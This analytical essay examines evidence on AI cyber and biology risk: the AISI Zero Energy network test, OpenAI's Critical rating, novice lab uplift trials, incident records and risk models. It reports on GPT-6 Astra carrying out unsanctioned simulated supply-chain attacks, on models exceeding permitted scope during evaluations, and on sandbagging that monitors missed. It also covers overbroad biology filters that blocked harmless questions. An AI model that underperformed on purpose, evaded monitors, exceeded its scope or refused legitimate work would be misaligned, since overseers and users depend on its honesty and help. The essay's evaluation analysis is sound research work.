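| Instrument | A rubric, raters and a task list | A simulated network and a rule for success |
| Measurement | β of 50 per cent | 12 successes in 12 runs |

Machine-learning researchers often build a test for a broad concept without first defining it precisely, according to Wallach and colleagues. Two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, for example, relied on crowdworkers without settling whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Without a definition, critics cannot tell whether a test measures the wrong thing or measures the right thing badly. An explicit definition also lets people who do not build AI debate what should be measured. A hospital's security manager may have no view on scoring software but a strong view on what "well-protected"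 should mean.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network, Zero Energy, had stronger security than an earlier one called The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

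| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted this with the five months AISI had needed to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The comparison does not show how long a human attacker would take.

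Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this network. Its true success rate there is at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But every run used the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could defeat.

The test conditions also limit what the result shows. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. It warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. The test could not show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage.

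Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI treats their position as that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

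Within those limits, the evidence of capability is strong. The models found routes that nobody had planted, and they could not have memorised the answers because AISI was using the network for the first time. AISI also reports that the models did original security research, including forming and testing hypotheses, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks.

Other tests support the ranking of the models but show less impressive absolute performance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks, reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of the company's sets of tests. On real software and hardware, however, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Exposure scores likewise agree more on the order of occupations than on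 how exposed they are.

### What the result means for OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches Critical, the highest cybersecurity level, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against "hardened targets" from start to finish.

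OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It later had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. The tests used special access for security work, not the standard product.

AISI considers its results consistent with the rating, particularly with the second way of reaching it. That support is valuable because it comes from outside the company, but it is incomplete. Zero Energy was only one target, and because of the setup error, the models may not have completed an attack "from start to finish". OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests are more relevant to the first way, but the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many". Irregular's results could count for or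 against the rating, depending on how a reader interprets "many".

The rating is still reasonable because the threshold concerns what a model can do, not how often it succeeds. A few well-documented successes can show that a model has an ability, even if it fails many other tests.

A Critical rating is a signal for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, not an estimate of the probability of harm, and those safeguards then affect the risk. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to give only a limited group of testers access to Astra's full power. OpenAI also reserved a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users and continued to monitor them. If these measures work, few attacks will involve the model, and the original warning may look exaggerated. Exposure scores rarely have this problem, since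 firms do not usually withhold AI from an occupation because its score is high.

### From a simulated network to real attacks

The Zero Energy result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company. That would require getting past the safeguards that AISI switched off, and AISI's report does not measure how hard this is. Attackers can also use other models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI found that these trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, restricting access to Astra will mainly give defenders time to prepare.

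On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed much of the change to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, but said attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. The rise therefore supports the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, but not the claim that original research by models such as Astra is causing them.

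The NCSC nevertheless treated AISI's result as a reason to act. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. The advice to improve basic security is sensible even if the Astra models are never used in an attack, because better security also protects against the attacks already happening.

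A model could also cause harm by attacking without being asked to. Zero Energy did not test this, because AISI told the models to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a separate test, in which GPT-6 Astra was given a security exercise and could go beyond what the instructions allowed. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Another AI system simulated the whole scenario, so no real attack took place, and AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour.

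OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well when writing software and badly when told to win a hacking exercise. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may recognise a test, which limits what its results show about behaviour outside tests.

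Some evidence comes from outside simulations. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. Models have also ignored limits within controlled test networks. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in one evaluation in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. These cases show that models sometimes exceed their instructions while hacking, but they are weaker evidence that a model would start hacking while doing ordinary work.

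### Why a failed test is weak reassurance

Tests can understate what a model can do if evaluators give it too little time, computing power or help. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have defeated Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. Token budgets vary widely between tests. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to estimate how fast hacking ability was growing, but gave some models up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

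According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, which raises annual growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Newer models then did better than projected. A company that tests a model once and relies on the result for a year could therefore badly underestimate what the next model can do.

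A test with too few attempts can also miss a capability. AISI reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who made ten attempts would have had a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that failed attempts did not alert the defenders.

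A model may even hold back on purpose. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed on some AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This possibility casts doubt on failures far more than on successes, because a model that breaks into a well-protected network must have the ability to do so.

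A perfect score does not show how much more a model could do. Both Astra models defeated Zero Energy every time, so only the time and cost show that the newer one is better. AISI therefore calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

The difficulty of a test affects how much an evaluator can learn from a pass or a failure. In the table's hypothetical example, the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability.

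| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the capability | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of passing without it | 5% | 40% |
| Probability of the capability after a pass | 93% | 70% |
| Probability of the capability after a failure | 24% | 8% |

Passing the hard test is alarming, but a model that fails it still has a 24 per cent chance of being dangerous. Failing the easy test is much more reassuring, as long as the evaluator tried seriously to make the model succeed. A company that wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold should therefore report that it failed easy tests despite generous budgets and many attempts.

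A failure on a hard test can understate what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never defeated Zero Energy, but it solved 17 per cent of the challenges rated hard in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware.

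## Human trials, incident records and risk models

An AI system that answers expert questions about viruses may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Uplift trials directly measure how much AI helps people. Researchers randomly assign some people to use AI and others to use only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete the same task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use "uplift" mainly for gains that could create risk, while others use it for any improvement in performance. METR's trial with software developers measured uplift in the broader sense.

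The same uplift can sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. If 10 in 1,000 people succeed without AI and 20 in 1,000 succeed with it, AI has doubled the success rate but added only one success per 100 people. How much an uplift matters also depends on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that state programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest gain for them could matter more than a large gain for a beginner.

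### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The non-profit Active Site ran it with partners in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience with the main laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but did not teach them laboratory technique.

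The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares what happened with the predictions 77 forecasters made before the results were known.

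| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Median of all forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, that interval is consistent with AI lowering the success rate to under 2 per cent or raising it to 17 per cent. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

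Other results suggest that AI helped a little. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it makes a very large average benefit from those models unlikely.

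The 5.2 per cent is not the chance that a novice with a chatbot could make a virus at home. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But they worked only four hours a day for eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

### Why test scores ran ahead of laboratory results

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on biology problems done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval from 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. In the laboratory trial,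 however, the AI group did no better on the main outcome, even though o3 was one of the models available.

The obvious explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and watching someone do a procedure may teach things that text cannot. Novices may also be bad at getting help from AI. In Zhang's study, AI working alone often did better than novices using it. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though participants who used AI more did not do noticeably better.

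The AI also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the completion rate at 21 per cent and made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The higher figure may overstate novices' practical skills, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

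The gap between tests and trial may therefore narrow as models improve. Better chatbots might not help much if hands-on skill were the whole problem, but errors in planning can disappear with the next model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard anyway, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

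Newer models still have trouble with scientific judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best agents met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had knowledge they had failed to use. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so the test may penalise an equally good alternative.

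The trial is therefore good evidence that knowledge tests overstated how much mid-2025 AI would help beginners in a laboratory. We can infer little from it about late-2026 models, or about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### Trials with stronger models

Active Site expects data from a new study of novices in 2026, according to *Active Site*, a project page from the research training programme MATS. Until those results appear, the evidence on stronger models comes mainly from written work.

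*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. With so few scores above zero, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference between the models. Both groups had AI, as in METR's pilot on a fixed research task, so the trial could test only whether Beam adds danger beyond Kimi K3, not whether either model is more dangerous than a search engine.

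Anthropic's models show clearer progress in a virology planning trial. *Section 2* (2026), a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. One critical error may be enough to make a plan fail, so a third fewer errors does not necessarily mean that a third more plans would work.

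By November 2026, Anthropic was testing expert teams with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In 27 of the 32 answers, participants said the task would have been impossible in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates of time saved are also based on opinion, and the software developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time they had saved.

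These uplift figures vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with no significant uplift, a 2025 trial in which Claude Opus 4 produced a 2.53-fold gain, and Zhang's fourfold gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such numbers directly, because some come from written plans and others from computer tasks or laboratory work. A rise from 1.4 to 4.16 between two studies may reflect only a change from laboratory work to computer tasks.

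Laboratory trials are slow but need not be unusually expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that its co-author gives as the cost of a leading set of biology test questions. But it took a team of four over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The co-author proposes a laboratory trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This works only if a company can act on a bad result, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

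### What misuse records count

Records of real misuse avoid the artificial setting of a trial but, much like usage logs, capture only part of what happens. A company's threat report describes misuse that its staff noticed on its own service and decided to publish. Public incident databases rely heavily on news stories and submitted cases. Neither source can cover misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer, or an attack whose victim never learns that the attacker used AI.

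A company may record more misuse because it monitors better. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse company A's model and the company catches 5 per cent of them, while 200 people misuse company B's and it catches half. B will report 100 cases and A only 50, although five times as many people misused A's model. Counts are also hard to compare because one record may be a single account, a criminal campaign or a news story about either.

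A recorded case of AI use does not show uplift. An attack counts as harm caused by AI only if it would have been impossible, less likely or less damaging without AI, and a threat report can rarely be used to establish this. A criminal who had a chatbot write a ransom note might have written it himself, just as a firm that cites AI in a dismissal letter might have cut the job anyway.

A few years without a rare disaster provide almost no information about how likely it is. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 0.3 per cent, the chance of four years without one would be 99 per cent. If the yearly chance were 3 per cent, it would still be 89 per cent. The record also covers years when models were weaker. Few recorded harms could mean that AI doesn't help attackers much, that few people want to use it for attacks, that safeguards work, or that nobody is detecting the attacks.

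A lack of recorded incidents is stronger evidence when the harm is common. If AI made fraud or routine cyberattacks much easier, banks and security agencies should notice a change, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did in autumn 2026. Records can also reveal failures that nobody was testing for. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

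### How a risk model works

Trials and incident records each cover only some of the steps between capability and harm. A quantitative risk model puts the steps into one calculation. In its simplest form, for cyberattacks:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

In this invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 50 firms a year, 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The 50 successful attacks cause $10 million of damage a year. A new AI model then raises the success rate to 5 per cent.

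| What changes | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the new model) | 100 | 50 | 1% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Only the success rate rises | 100 | 50 | 5% | $200,000 | $50 million |
| Defenders use AI to fix more flaws | 100 | 50 | 2% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Victims recover faster | 100 | 50 | 5% | $100,000 | $25 million |
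| Easier attacks attract more crime | 200 | 100 | 5% | $200,000 | $200 million |

Harm rises fivefold only in the second row, where everything else stays the same. It doubles with better defence, and rises twentyfold with more attackers and more attempts. A test of hacking ability mostly provides evidence about the success rate, so a claim that risk has risen fivefold because a model is five times as successful rests on three unstated assumptions about the other terms. Those terms probably won't stay fixed, because a model that makes attacks more successful usually makes them cheaper too.

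Benchmark scores are hard to convert into values for a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) rejects a direct formula because the links between capability and risk are too complex. Instead, it uses expert estimates, a method borrowed from industries such as nuclear power. Experts consider an AI system that can complete a particular benchmark task and estimate, for example, what an attacker's success rate would be. Repeating this for easier and harder tasks gives a rough scale for converting test results into values for the model.

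*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each combination of risk factor and benchmark task, every expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gives 50 sets of estimates, or 200 numbers, in every round. The process takes weeks or months.

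The researchers who built these models also tried panels of experts simulated by language models. These panels are much faster than human ones, and researchers can rerun them whenever a new AI system appears. But *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also studies such panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were biased upwards. As with AI-rated exposure scores, simulated experts can agree because they share the same error.

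Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain. If each of the four terms in the simple model could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 if all the errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a factor of about nine is more realistic. An estimate of $50 million would then be compatible with anything from about $6 million to $450 million. The calculation is still useful for finding which assumption matters most and for comparing two safeguards under the same assumptions.

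### How far apart the experts are

The forecasters in the Active Site study were 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 people with strong forecasting records. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the estimates varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

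That range matters for policy because a government could judge the same safeguard wasteful or a clear bargain depending on which forecaster it asked. Suppose a safeguard would prevent one in a hundred such outbreaks, and each outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard would be worth $500,000 a year at the lower estimate, $30 million at the median and $100 million at the higher one.

Of the 65 forecasters who learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved much closer together. However, the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, and people can converge without becoming more accurate.

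They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 per cent of the internet group. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk about doubled, to 0.7 per cent. That rise is much smaller than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, which makes sense if most novices don't want to cause an outbreak and many outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI.

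### Acting before harm is observed

The case for acting on capability evidence alone rests on timing. The trial's co-author at METR says filters that block dangerous biology requests take months to build, and argues that companies should have them working before a trial shows they are needed. Using them early also gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. Waiting for incidents to accumulate is a bad way to measure risk when the harm could be a pandemic.

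Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released the public version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a group that novice trials do not cover.

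The objection is that capability evidence has already led people to overestimate the danger at least once. AI did well on biology tests, and the median forecaster expected it to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but AI produced no measurable increase. Precautions also have immediate drawbacks. Suppose a filter checks a million biology questions, ten of them malicious. If it blocks nine of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest, it will stop about 10,000 harmless questions from students, doctors and researchers, some of whom may be working on vaccines.

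Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. The change suggests that the original blocks were much too broad, but also shows that a company can correct an excessive safeguard within months.

More seriously, a precautionary policy can become impossible to refute. No evidence would count in favour of relaxing restrictions if people treated high test scores as a reason to impose them, but blamed disappointing trials on unskilled participants and a lack of recorded incidents on poor detection. Companies could avoid this by stating in advance which results would lead them to tighten or loosen their safeguards, but they do not always do so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached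 the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have done so.

On balance, the evidence supports precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as filters on the riskiest requests to a hosted model. The evidence for broad restrictions on ordinary biology is weaker. Releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse, because if a later trial shows large uplift, the developer cannot add the missing safeguard to copies that other people already hold.
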